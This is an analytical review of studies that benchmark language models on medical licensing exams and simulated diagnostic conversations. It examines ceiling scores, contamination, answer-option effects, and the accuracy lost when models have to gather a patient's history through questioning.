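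The lead over the doctors is too large to be due to chance, but its meaning depends on who the doctors were. They were GPs and GP registrars (doctors in GP training) who had used SelfTest, which the RCGP offers to GPs at every stage, from revision for the AKT to preparation for annual appraisals. Some may have just started revising, and others may have passed the exam years before. They had less reason to try hard than exam candidates do, though they were free to look things up. Their 73% is close to the 75% that AKT candidates averaged in July 2026, which suggests that the questions are roughly as hard as those in the AKT. The 73% is not a pass mark, because these 100 questions have none.

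The College's chair, Kamila Hawthorne, pointed out that the study did not have access to the AKT question bank, which the RCGP keeps secure because it reuses questions. SelfTest, by contrast, is designed to show doctors both questions and answers. Hawthorne also said that being a GP is "far more than having good clinical knowledge", which is why the MRCGP has two other parts, and that trainees could not use AI in the exam. These points do not cast doubt on the scores themselves, and Armitage largely agrees with her about the scores' limits. He told Digital Health that models are unlikely ever to replace GPs fully, partly because useful facts in real general practice are often buried in irrelevant material, while exam questions set them out neatly.

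### Scores at the ceiling

Results for 2026 models come mainly from exams outside the UK. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol correctly answered 171 of 172 questions from Spanish specialty-training exams. It scored the same in Spanish and English, and with step-by-step reasoning on or off. GPT-6 Luna, from the same family, answered 168 correctly, and the difference was not statistically significant.

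A score like this still shows that when a question contains all the facts about a patient, the model nearly always draws the right conclusions from them. It also sets a useful minimum standard, because a new model that scored 75% would now be well behind the alternatives. But a model that scores 99% on 100 questions could have a true error rate of about 5%.

Near-perfect scores are much less useful for choosing between models. Suppose one model's true accuracy is 99% and another's is 98%. Even if the stronger model got every question right that the weaker one did, a researcher would need roughly 780 shared questions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If only one of the two models was right on 3% of questions, the researcher would need about 2,350. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* tested four models on 793 questions from the Japanese licensing exam. They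 scored between 95.6% and 97.2%, and no pair differed significantly.

Scoring rules can change a model's score by more than a gap of that size. Models sometimes fail to give a usable answer at the first attempt. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026), counting the first valid answer instead of the first attempt raised the scores of 15 models by 0.08 to 5.26 percentage points.

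Errors in the answer key also become important. GPT-6 Sol's answer differed from the key on only one question, which was about preventing hip fractures. The question dated from 2011–2012, and several other models missed it too. Medical advice may have changed since then, in which case the model was marked wrong for giving current advice.

Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, found the same pattern on a larger scale. They tested twelve models on 3,076 questions from four medical question sets, and all twelve were marked wrong on 107. On 94 of those, at least eight models chose the same answer. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, reviewed the 107 and judged the answer key wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65. No clinician checked those judgements, and models with similar training can share a mistake. But if many of the judgements are right, part of the gap between 97% and 100%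 comes from faulty keys.

### Whether the models had seen the questions

In August 2023, Armitage thought it unlikely that GPT-4's training data contained the practice questions, a problem known as contamination, because the web page with the questions dated from August 2022 and the training data ended in September 2021. However, the address of the question file includes "2021", so the questions may have been online earlier. He also took GPT-4's detailed explanations, which were not in the practice paper, as a sign of understanding. These explanations are weak evidence of understanding, since a model can write a plausible explanation for an answer it remembers.

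A better test compares old questions with ones that cannot have been in the training data. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* compared published questions with new ones written by experts. The models scored near the maximum on both, with no detectable difference. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that six models recognised questions from the 2015, 2020 and 2026 editions of two Polish exams. The signs were limited and about equally common in all three years, whereas contamination should have made them much less common for the 2026 questions.

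Nananukul and Kejriwal used a more direct method on 2,576 of their questions, showing each model only the four answer options and asking it to reconstruct the question. Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Plus succeeded on 26.8% of the questions and GPT-5.6 Luna on 25.9%. The models may have inferred some of these questions rather than recalled them, because a distinctive set of options can reveal the subject.

They then compared each model's accuracy on the questions it could and could not reconstruct. Accuracy averaged 88.4% on the first group and 81.0% on the second. If familiarity caused the whole 7.4-point gap, it would add only about two points to the score of a model that could reconstruct a quarter of the questions. This may be an overestimate, because easy questions are probably easier both to answer and to reconstruct. But the effect could also be larger, because a model may have seen questions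 it cannot reproduce.

None of these studies used SelfTest, and the developers of the four models that Armitage tested in 2025 do not publish their full training data. Contamination could therefore be worse in SelfTest than in the other question sets, but it would have to be far worse to explain the models' 22-point lead over the doctors.

### What the answer options contribute

Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the answer options from the 2,576 questions and asked for free-text answers, to measure how much models gain from seeing the options. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, compared each answer with the key. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and every one of the twelve models did significantly worse. The table shows five of them. MedGemma is a Google model specialised for medicine.

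| Model | With options | Without options | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.8% | 65.9% | 24 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 89.6% | 60.8% | 29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.9% | 60.0% | 29 |
| MedGemma 27B | 86.1% | 48.5% | 38 |
| MedGemma 4B | 78.8% | 38.8% | 40 |

(The paper gives the drops for the MedGemma models. The free-text scores of the other three follow, to within a few tenths of a point, from its figures for total cost and cost per correct answer.)

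Random guessing explains part of the drop. A model that knew 50.9% of the answers and guessed the rest from four options would score about 63%, leaving 19 points unexplained. Some questions also make no sense without their options, such as one that begins "In mandibular primary second molar the true statement is". Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (*ReMedQA*, 2026) could turn only about 3,000 of 4,183 questions from the same Indian source into free-text questions. If a similar share of Nananukul and Kejriwal's Indian questions were unanswerable without options, that could account for about eight points, although this overlaps with the effect of guessing. Unanswerable questions cannot be the main explanation, because accuracy also fell by about 28 points on MedBullets, a set of clinical cases that resemble AKT questions more closely.

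The rest of the drop comes from models no longer being able to recognise the right option or eliminate wrong ones, and from differences in marking. A free-text answer can be medically reasonable and still not match the key. Cocchieri and colleagues rewrote the final sentence of each question to suit free text and had a second model check answers that matched none of the original options. Smaller models then often did better in free text than on multiple choice. Nananukul and Kejriwal found the opposite, so the 31-point average drop can't be treated as a fixed property of language models. Neither team asked doctors to answer without options, so it is unknown whether models' scores drop more than people's would.

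Some models can also extract information from the options alone. Cocchieri and colleagues report that several large models scored above 50% with the question hidden, when guessing would give 25%. Question writers may make the correct option stand out, for instance by writing the wrong ones as variations on it. Questions with images seem less vulnerable. *JMed48k* (2026) tested GPT-5 on Japanese licensing questions with the figures removed, and the model often declined to answer. When told to guess on 260 questions it had declined, it got 25% right, against about 20% by chance. This result may understate how much the options reveal in image questions generally, because GPT-5 had presumably already answered those with the most revealing options.

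### Changing the questions

A model can also get answers right by matching familiar patterns, such as linking a rash after a tick bite to Lyme disease, without considering whether the rest of the case fits. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested for this by replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers". In the question about the woman with stiff shoulders, this would replace option D, polymyalgia rheumatica, and the candidate would have to reject fibromyalgia, hypothyroidism, osteoarthritis and polymyositis. A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of 100 altered questions from a US licensing-exam set.

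| Model | Original | Altered | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

The paper's text assigns the drops of 26.5, 33.8 and 36.8 points among Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o differently from the table, so those three rows are uncertain. The two reasoning models clearly had the smallest drops.

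The design of the experiment cannot establish that the drops reflect reliance on patterns, as Bedi and colleagues interpret them. "None of the other answers" was correct every time, so a program that always chose it would have scored 100%, and one biased against it would have done badly however well it reasoned. When Lasik and colleagues altered Polish exam questions, only one of their 21 models improved, a small medical model called MediPhi, and it did so by overusing the "none" option. A fairer experiment would include questions where that option is present but wrong, and would give the same test to doctors.

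Lasik and colleagues also altered the questions in several other ways, including making some free-text and asking for every correct statement in others. The score of the best model, Qwen3.5-122B, fell by 28.4 points on the English versions of the exams and 31 points on the Polish. Some of that drop is due to the altered questions being harder. Someone guessing has a one in five chance of choosing the right answer from five options, but only about a one in 30 chance of picking exactly the right set from five statements.

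#### Trap questions

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents 100 new questions in which the familiar response is wrong. In one, a patient on blood thinners is less alert than usual, which would normally suggest bleeding in the brain and call for an urgent scan. But the patient was born without a brain, so the right answer is to gather more information. Five doctors averaged 66%, while the best models available in December 2024 scored between 48% and 52%.

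A year later, Shidara, Prem and colleagues gave the same questions to newer reasoning models (*Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*, 2026). Claude 4.1 Opus scored 75%, and its score, like those of GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 Fast, did not differ significantly from the doctors'. On the 20 questions that most of the doctors got wrong, Claude was consistently right on 55% and consistently wrong on 25%.

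The newer models had therefore caught up with doctors, but some of the traps still misled them. Some of the improvement could come from the models having seen the questions in training, because Kim and colleagues had put them online. The scenarios are also very different from general practice, and five doctors are too few for a precise comparison.

#### Changing one detail about the patient

Models still make mistakes when the changes to a case are more ordinary. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (2026) gave 28 models pairs of prescribing cases that differed in one fact about the patient. On average, the models responded correctly 57.7% of the time when the change made a safety warning necessary, but only 37.1% of the time when it made one unnecessary, and 25 of the 28 models showed this imbalance. Proprietary models did best on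 the altered cases, at 56.2%, while models specialised for medicine averaged 38.3%.

The errors suggest that the models often applied a correct general rule too broadly, for example to a use of the drug that is an exception to the rule. An unnecessary warning is usually safer than a missing one, but it can deprive a patient of a useful medicine.

A model can also choose the correct answer while being wrong about the other options. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) asked small open models to explain their answers to 108 questions from the Spanish exam. Correct answers often came with a false reason for rejecting another option, and the models' confidence did not reflect these errors. The exact frequency is uncertain because the model that graded the explanations sometimes marked sound reasons as wrong.

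## The same cases given in full and by conversation

Written exam questions test what a language model can do with the facts it is given. To measure how much accuracy it loses when it has to obtain them through questions, researchers give the model each case twice, once in full and once as a conversation.

Babylon's exam results could not show how much accuracy the software lost by having to gather information through questions, because its AKT and CSA cases may have differed in difficulty. The software diagnosed 27 of the 36 CSA cases question by question. Its gathering loss would be 19 percentage points if it could have diagnosed 34 of them from the full text, but zero if it could have diagnosed only 27.

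Using the same cases in both formats removes differences in case difficulty, but a model may still score lower in conversation for several reasons. It may fail to ask for a fact, lose track of one it obtained, break the rules of the simulation or get a poor answer from the simulated patient. The better experiments include extra conditions to separate these causes.

### CRAFT-MD and the summarised conversation

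Two benchmarks from 2024 were early steps towards such tests. MediQ reworked exam vignettes so that a model starts with part of the case and asks for the rest, according to *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026). AgentClinic added a simulated source of test results to the simulated patient, and Chiu and colleagues report that models did much worse on AgentClinic than on single questions.

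Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, went further with a method called CRAFT-MD. They used 2,000 vignettes, of which 1,800 came from US licensing-exam questions in 12 specialties and 200 were skin cases. A language model played the patient and answered in lay terms from the vignette. The model under test diagnosed each case under four conditions:

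- Vignette: it read the whole case.
- Conversation: it questioned the patient until it was confident of a diagnosis.
- Opening only: it heard the patient's first description and could ask nothing.
- Summary: it read a single paragraph containing only what the patient had disclosed in the conversation.

The researchers ran every condition with four answer options and again without any.

| Model | Options | Vignette | Summary | Conversation | Opening only |
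|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Yes | 82.0% | 66.9% | 62.7% | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | 65.7% | 50.7% | 46.7% | 43.5% |
| Mistral 7B v2 | Yes | 63.7% | 51.3% | 42.6% | 44.8% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | Yes | 39.5% | 33.5% | 31.9% | 30.4% |
| GPT-4 | No | 48.6% | 27.2% | 26.4% | 13.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | No | 37.5% | 17.4% | 16.9% | 12.3% |
| Mistral 7B v2 | No | 22.2% | 5.6% | 6.6% | 5.6% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | No | 16.9% | 8.1% | 6.6% | 6.5% |

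With answer options, GPT-4's accuracy was 19.3 percentage points lower when it had to ask for the details of a case than when it was given the full vignette. Without options, it was 22.2 points lower. Asking questions raised its accuracy without options from 13.3% to 26.4%, but it still missed much of what the vignette contained.

The summary holds the same facts as the conversation, so any improvement on the conversation score comes from having those facts in one place. With options, the summary recovered 4.2 of the 19.3 points GPT-4 lost in conversation. Without options, it recovered 0.8 of 22.2, which was not statistically significant. Most of the remaining gap between the summary and the vignette must come from facts the model never obtained. Mistral is a partial exception, because with options the summary recovered 8.7 of its 21.1 lost points.

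The models missed some facts because of their instructions. Johri and colleagues told them to ask about symptoms, medical history, medicines and family history, but did not mention examination findings or test results, which licensing-exam vignettes often include. A model that followed the instructions closely would have lost accuracy however well it questioned the patient.

Dermatologists who checked 180 of the conversations judged that GPT-4 had collected the complete relevant history in 71% of its conversations, compared with 9% for Mistral. The simulated patient gave relevant and complete answers 94% of the time, and the language model that graded the diagnoses agreed with the experts on 93% of them. On the skin vignettes, dermatologists scored 86% with answer options and 87% without. GPT-4's accuracy over all the vignettes fell by 33 percentage points without the options, so doctors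 seem to depend on them much less, at least in their own specialty.

A separate team later applied the method to neurosurgical board questions, in *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation*, and again found lower accuracy in conversation.

### Hx2Dx

The models in CRAFT-MD are now several generations old. In November 2026, Ravenda and colleagues published results for seven newer models on Hx2Dx, the benchmark of 1,000 *New England Journal of Medicine* case reports from 1992 to 2026. The researchers left out patients who could not speak for themselves, such as those in a coma, because the model has to take the history from the patient. In both formats, the model receives scans, electrocardiograms and pathology slides as images.

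A diagnosis counted as a success if it was correct or partly correct. "Partly correct" meant the model named the right category or mechanism of disease but not the specific condition.

| Model | Full case | Conversation | Gathering loss (points) | Fully correct in conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.9% | 47.4% | 36.5 | 27.6% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 79.7% | 54.4% | 25.3 | 36.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.1% | 50.3% | 24.8 | 32.7% |
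| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.7% | 38.5% | 36.2 | 19.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9% | 23.6% | 34.3 | 7.7% |
| Ministral 8B | 56.1% | 21.9% | 34.2 | 6.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 25.7% | 29.4 | 6.2% |

Every loss of accuracy from full cases to conversation was statistically significant. GPT-6 Luna was the best model on full cases but came third in conversation, so a hospital that used full-case scores to choose a model for history-taking would not have picked the best one. GPT-6 Luna lost the most points, but Llama 4 Scout and Ministral 8B lost more in proportion, keeping only about 40% of their full-case accuracy compared with GPT-6 Luna's 56%.

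Asking more questions did not reliably improve accuracy. GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 3 used nearly all of the 50 turns allowed, yet their accuracy differed by more than 20 points. Gemini and Llama stopped after about 20 to 25 turns, and their results also differed widely. Within each model, conversations that ended in a wrong diagnosis were no shorter than the others. GLM, the most accurate model in conversation, requested many more investigations than any other. The 50-turn limit may have lowered GPT-6 Luna's accuracy by forcing a diagnosis too early.

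Ravenda and colleagues did not test any doctors, so the losses do not show how far the models fall short of a human interviewer. A good physician who started from one sentence would also miss some of what is in the full report.

### Swapping the transcripts

To find out whether models failed at asking questions or at interpreting the answers, Ravenda and colleagues gave the other models GLM's 1,000 conversations, without its final diagnoses, as if those models had conducted them.

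| Model | Own conversation | GLM's conversation | Full case | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 23.6% | 48.0% | 57.9% | 71% |
| Ministral 8B | 21.9% | 45.9% | 56.1% | 70% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25.7% | 44.9% | 55.1% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 38.5% | 52.2% | 74.7% | 38% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 47.4% | 56.3% | 83.9% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 50.3% | 54.1% | 75.1% | 15% |

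Llama 4 Scout regained 24.4 of the 34.3 points it had lost, with no change to its medical knowledge. The gap between the best and worst models shrank from 32.5 points to 11.4. Ravenda and colleagues conclude that poor performance in conversation is "predominantly a failure of evidence acquisition".

For the three weakest models, the experiment supports that conclusion fairly well, though GLM's transcripts gave them more than raw evidence. The transcripts included GLM's written readings of the images, so a model that could not interpret a scan got GLM's interpretation. GLM's questions were also clues. A request for a tuberculosis test shows that a stronger model suspected tuberculosis, much as the absent symptoms listed in a vignette show what its author thought was relevant. Some of the 24.4 points therefore came from GLM's reasoning.

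For the stronger models, the experiment leaves most of the loss unexplained. GPT-6 Luna recovered only 8.9 of the 36.5 points it had lost. The other 27.6 may be missing because GLM never obtained the decisive evidence, as Ravenda and colleagues assume, or because GPT-6 Luna reasons less well when the evidence is scattered over dozens of turns. Giving GPT-6 Luna a one-paragraph summary of each GLM transcript, like the summaries in CRAFT-MD, could show which explanation is right. If it still scored about 56%, the cause would be missing evidence, whereas a rise towards 84% would mean that the long conversation had lowered its score.

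### Other explanations for the loss

#### Tests and hindsight in the full case

Part of the loss on Hx2Dx may come from decisive tests that a model did not think to request, however good its history-taking.

An older experiment suggests how much examinations and tests add in simpler cases. *Importance of Patient History in Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Medical Diagnosis* (Fukuzawa, Yanagita and colleagues, 2024) tested ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, on 30 of the vignettes from Semigran's audit of symptom checkers. ChatGPT diagnosed 23 correctly (77%) from the history alone and 28 (93%) when it also had the examination findings and test results. All five cases that changed went from wrong to right. If the extra information made no difference, all five would change in the same direction about 6% of the time. In two of the five, ChatGPT had declined to choose a single diagnosis from the history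 alone. ChatGPT received the whole history at once and asked no questions, so the 17-point difference measures the value of examinations and tests, not of asking good questions.

Hindsight can also raise full-case scores, because doctors write up a case after they know the diagnosis. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, gave four language models different versions of the same 1,053 emergency admissions and asked them to choose from 50 groups of diagnoses. The models were right in 25.4% of cases when they saw the patient's earlier medical history and what staff recorded on arrival. They scored 39.7% on benchmark-style summaries and 45.3% on the history in the discharge summary. Deleting the names of diagnoses left the gaps unchanged.

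Zhu and colleagues call these gaps an upper limit on the effect of hindsight, since the arrival record lacks the detailed history a doctor would have taken at the bedside. Models that had to order tests also scored higher with benchmark-style text, so hindsight is not limited to the full-case format. But Hx2Dx uses reports written after the diagnosis, and a model that gets the whole case at once benefits from all of the author's choices about what to include. Part of what a model misses in conversation may therefore be information that nobody had organised so helpfully when the real patient arrived.

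#### A language model as patient and grader

In Hx2Dx, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite plays the patient, supplies the test results and grades the diagnoses. It is also one of the seven models tested. Ravenda and colleagues do not report having doctors check its work. It does not seem to have favoured itself, since it came fourth in both formats and had the second-largest loss.

Random grading errors could not have created the losses. Suppose the grader marks a fraction e of right answers wrong and the same fraction of wrong answers right. A model whose true accuracy is a then appears to score

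a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e),

so every difference between two scores shrinks by the factor 1 − 2e. With an error rate of 7%, roughly what the dermatologists found in CRAFT-MD, a true loss of 40 points would look like 34.

Errors by the simulated patient are a bigger concern because they affect scores only when the case is given by conversation. A patient who misunderstands a question or leaves out part of the answer makes the gathering loss look larger than it is. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which models' scores changed substantially when the patient simulator was replaced. Hx2Dx's strict script reduces the risk of invented findings but not of incomplete answers.

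Giving credit for partly correct answers probably makes the loss look smaller. The test that identifies the exact condition often comes late in an investigation, and the full case always includes it if the original doctors did it. A model in conversation may identify only the right category. Of GPT-6 Luna's 474 successes in conversation, 198 were only partly correct, as were between two thirds and three quarters of the successes of the three weakest models. The order of the top four in conversation stays the same if only fully correct answers count.

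#### The effect of a long dialogue

A model can have every relevant fact and still reason worse because it received them over many turns. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) tested this with 48 arithmetic problems, each split into four to nine messages. The model saw all the user's messages so far, either with or without its own earlier replies, so it had the same information about the problem in both conditions.

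| Model | Own replies removed | Own replies kept | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.6% | 68.8% | 20.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.4% | 6.3% | 29.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 95.8% | 85.4% | 10.4 |

The drop for Llama 4 Scout was not statistically significant. Şenol also describes earlier work in which Laban and colleagues split complete tasks across several turns. They found that models answered too early and then stuck to their first answer, a fault doctors call anchoring.

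In a second experiment, Şenol had models keep track of budgets, stock and similar quantities over 100 turns. Accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within 20 turns, although the questions did not get harder. Replacing the transcript with a correct summary of the current quantities kept accuracy 52 to 59 percentage points higher. Diagnosis is probably less vulnerable, because one mistake makes a running total wrong, whereas most facts in a medical history stay true as others are added.

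Llama 4 Scout was also tested in Hx2Dx, where it scored 9.9 points lower with GLM's transcripts than with the full cases. A dialogue effect of 10 points would explain the whole gap, but arithmetic and diagnosis are too different for the match to prove anything. The CRAFT-MD summaries suggest a smaller effect in medicine, but they come from older models. The effect could also be larger in a 50-turn encounter than in a short one.

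#### Asking as a form of reasoning

Gathering evidence and reasoning about it are also harder to separate than the transcript swap implies. A model that never considers a disease will not ask the question that would reveal it. *DIPSY* (2026), a benchmark of simulated psychiatric interviews, includes one in which the model wrongly diagnosed major depression. It had collected enough evidence to support that diagnosis but failed to account for the evidence against it. Better questions might have helped, but the model would first have needed to consider that its diagnosis could be wrong.

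Poor information gathering is still the best explanation for most of the loss in the weaker models. In the stronger models it is probably the largest single cause, but the swap directly accounts for only 15% to 38% of their loss.

### Losses on other benchmarks

In October 2025, Chiu and colleagues reported accuracy losses of a similar size on VivaBench, their benchmark modelled on oral medical exams. Its 990 doctor-reviewed cases come from published case reports. The table gives top-1 accuracy at three points.

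| Model | After history and examination | After tests | Full case | Gathering loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17% | 35% | 69% | 34 |
| o4-mini | 15% | 32% | 63% | 31 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12% | 23% | 61% | 38 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 10% | 16% | 60% | 44 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8% | 23% | 52% | 29 |
| Qwen 3 | 10% | 21% | 47% | 26 |

These models stopped early, after an average of 5.5 to 8.9 actions per case. The Hx2Dx models took far more turns and still lost 25 to 37 points, which is further evidence that taking more turns does not solve the problem by itself. When the models had all the facts, the right answer was often near the top of the list. Gemini's top-3 accuracy was 84% on full cases, but only 46% after it had gathered the evidence itself.

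*AutoMedic* (Oh, Park and Kim, 2025) turns ordinary multiple-choice questions into consultations. It extracts a patient profile from the question, gives the history to a simulated patient and the test results to a simulated member of staff, and shows the doctor model only the patient's age and sex. After at most 20 turns, the doctor model sees the original question and its answer options. Every model scored lower this way than on the written questions, but the gap for Claude Sonnet 4 was minimal. Across all the models and question sets, written and conversational accuracy correlated at 0.75.

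Only some medical questions can be turned into consultations. More than 90% of the questions in two sets written in the style of the US licensing exam were suitable, compared with 10% to 15% in three broader sets that include many questions about facts and mechanisms. The model is also not given the question during the consultation, so it might focus on finding the diagnosis and then have to choose a treatment.

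Some of the losses had more to do with handling the conversation than with medicine. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 ended conversations inappropriately, and Med42, a medical model, answered its own questions without waiting for the patient. Most of the medically specialised models did worse than general ones. Oh and colleagues suggest that training on written medical questions had weakened their ability to hold a conversation.

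Oh and colleagues combine the two formats in one accuracy score by multiplying conversational accuracy by the ratio of conversational to written accuracy. A model that scores 80% on written questions and 60% in conversation gets 0.60 × 0.60/0.80 = 0.450. A model that scores 60% and 52% gets 0.52 × 0.52/0.60 = 0.451 and ranks slightly higher, although it would misdiagnose more patients. Reporting the two accuracies separately avoids this problem.

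### Training a model to take histories

If weak questioning causes much of the loss, training a model to ask better questions should raise its accuracy. Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Note2Chat* with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They took hospital notes for 4,972 patients with one of ten conditions, including pneumonia, heart failure and deep vein thrombosis, and had GPT-4o turn the notes into conversations between a doctor and a patient.

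In training, the model first learned to imitate these conversations. It then practised on a simulated patient, and the researchers kept the conversations that reached the right diagnosis and uncovered the most findings. Finally, they showed the model pairs of better and worse responses and trained it to prefer the better ones. In the most successful version, before each question, the model also wrote a private summary of the information it had and a reason for asking that question.

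| Model | Findings uncovered | Top-1 accuracy | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 15.7% | 38.8% | 10.3 |
| GPT-4o | 33.2% | 49.0% | 22.9 |
| Trained on whole conversations | 55.4% | 62.0% | 27.5 |
| Trained turn by turn, with summaries | 46.2% | 70.0% | 17.3 |

The trained model beat GPT-4o by 21 points, so a small model can learn to take a much better history. The version with summaries uncovered fewer findings than the one trained on whole conversations, yet it diagnosed more patients correctly. This may be because keeping the facts organised matters as well as obtaining them, although the two versions also learned from different training examples.

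Better questioning may not explain the whole rise from 38.8% to 70.0%. The training and test patients had the same ten conditions, so the model could also have learned which diagnoses to expect. Zhou and colleagues found that the trained model and a practising clinician performed similarly on 20 cases, but a large difference could easily go undetected with so few cases. The main experiments also didn't test the model on cases given in full, so they cannot show how much of the accuracy originally lost when the model had to gather the information itself was recovered by training.

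### From hospital cases to general practice

None of these experiments used UK GP licensing cases. VivaBench's developers drew on sample scenarios from PACES, the British clinical exam for hospital doctors, but all the cases that passed their review came from published case reports. In Hx2Dx, 650 of the 1,000 cases are in infectious diseases, oncology, haematology, rheumatology or neurology. Journals choose such cases because they are unusual or instructive.

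The loss would probably be smaller on SCA-style cases, which have few hidden test results and more forthcoming patients. GPT-4 lost about 20 points on the exam vignettes in CRAFT-MD, fewer than any of the newer models lost on Hx2Dx, although the two results aren't directly comparable because the models and scoring differ. But a model that asks poor questions in an SCA-style case cannot make up for them by ordering a scan. The best evidence would come from running a set of these cases in both formats, with doctors as well as models taking the history.

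These experiments also did not measure the gathering loss for the strongest models of late 2026. Hx2Dx did not include GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 or any Claude model, and Ravenda and colleagues say that larger reasoning models still need testing. GPT-6 Luna's results are a reason not to assume that a model with a higher full-case score will have a smaller loss.

*TeleMedBench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested several newer models, including Claude Opus 5, in simulated online consultations. The patients raise worries of their own, as SCA patients do, and 262 of the 579 public cases come from teaching material for simulated-patient encounters. To pass a case, a model must make sound clinical decisions, communicate well and use the record-keeping tools correctly. The best model in the main comparison passed 23.4% of cases. Claude Opus 5 was among the leaders on clinical decisions, but poor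 tool use lowered its overall score, so a low pass rate does not necessarily mean poor history-taking or diagnosis. Each case has a complete patient script, and giving models that script at the start would provide the missing full-case score.

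## Simulated consultations with people playing the patient

People still play the patients in the Simulated Consultation Assessment (SCA), although a language model can do it cheaply and at any hour. Using human role-players lets researchers test doctors and software in the same consultations, as Babylon did in 2018 with 100 vignettes and seven GPs. Two later studies, both run by companies testing their own products, used more cases.

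### Seven GPs and eight symptom checkers

*How accurate are digital symptom assessment apps for suggesting conditions* (Gilbert, Mehl and colleagues, 2020) compared eight symptom checkers with seven GPs. Ada Health, the Berlin company that makes the Ada symptom checker, paid for the study. The GPs took histories by telephone from an experienced doctor who had led the writing of the 200 vignettes and played every patient. Five GPs completed all 200 consultations, and the other two stopped after 130 and 100. Eight more doctors entered the vignettes into the programs and answered the programs' questions. A panel then decided which suggestions matched the reference diagnosis, without knowing whether they came from a GP or a program.

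| | Vignettes with a diagnosis offered | Top-3 accuracy, all vignettes | Top-3 accuracy, answered vignettes | Safe triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPs (average) | – | 82.1% | – | 97.0% |
| Ada | 99.0% | 70.5% | 71% | 97.0% |
| Buoy | 88.5% | 43.0% | 49% | 80.0% |
| K Health | 74.5% | 36.0% | 48% | 81.3% |
| Mediktor | 80.5% | 36.0% | 45% | 87.3% |
| WebMD | 93.0% | 35.5% | 38% | not comparable |
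| Babylon | 51.5% | 32.0% | 62% | 95.1% |
| Symptomate | 61.5% | 27.5% | 45% | 97.8% |
| Your.MD | 64.5% | 23.5% | 36% | 92.6% |

The figures for answered vignettes are accuracy on all vignettes divided by the share that received a diagnosis. Babylon ranks second among the programs on this measure, compared with sixth on all vignettes. It offered a diagnosis for only 103 of the 200 patients, but its top three included the right one for 64 of those 103. Babylon's own role-plays used only conditions in its model, so they could not measure how often it would fail to offer a diagnosis.

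Every GP beat every program on top-1 accuracy. The triage results were closer, partly because the definition of safety was generous. Advice counted as safe if it was no more than one level less urgent than the answer key on a six-level scale, so telling a patient who needed an ambulance to make their own way to hospital could count as safe. Babylon's 2018 study did not allow this one-level margin, so its safety figures are not comparable with these.

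Sixteen of the 17 authors list Ada as their affiliation, two Ada employees helped write the vignettes, and four of the seven GPs had worked for the company's telehealth service. Outside doctors set the answer key, which removes one source of bias. But people who know a product may unintentionally write cases that suit it, and outsiders cannot check for this because Ada kept the vignettes private for use in later tests. Ada's lead of 27.5 points over the next-best program is far too large to be due to chance, but it is unclear how much of that lead would remain on cases written by someone else.

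Sixty-four of the vignettes came from transcripts of real calls to NHS Direct, a former telephone advice service, and the team made up the rest. The GPs' top-3 accuracy was 11.7 points higher on the invented cases. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that the two sets differed in complexity and ambiguity, among other things. If invented cases are usually simpler and less ambiguous than real ones, scores on them will overstate the accuracy of both doctors and software.

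### AMIE

In January 2024, a team at Google described AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a language model trained for diagnostic conversation. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu and colleagues, 2024) compared it with 20 primary care physicians, the equivalent of GPs, in an examination modelled on an OSCE. The peer-reviewed version, *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Nature*.

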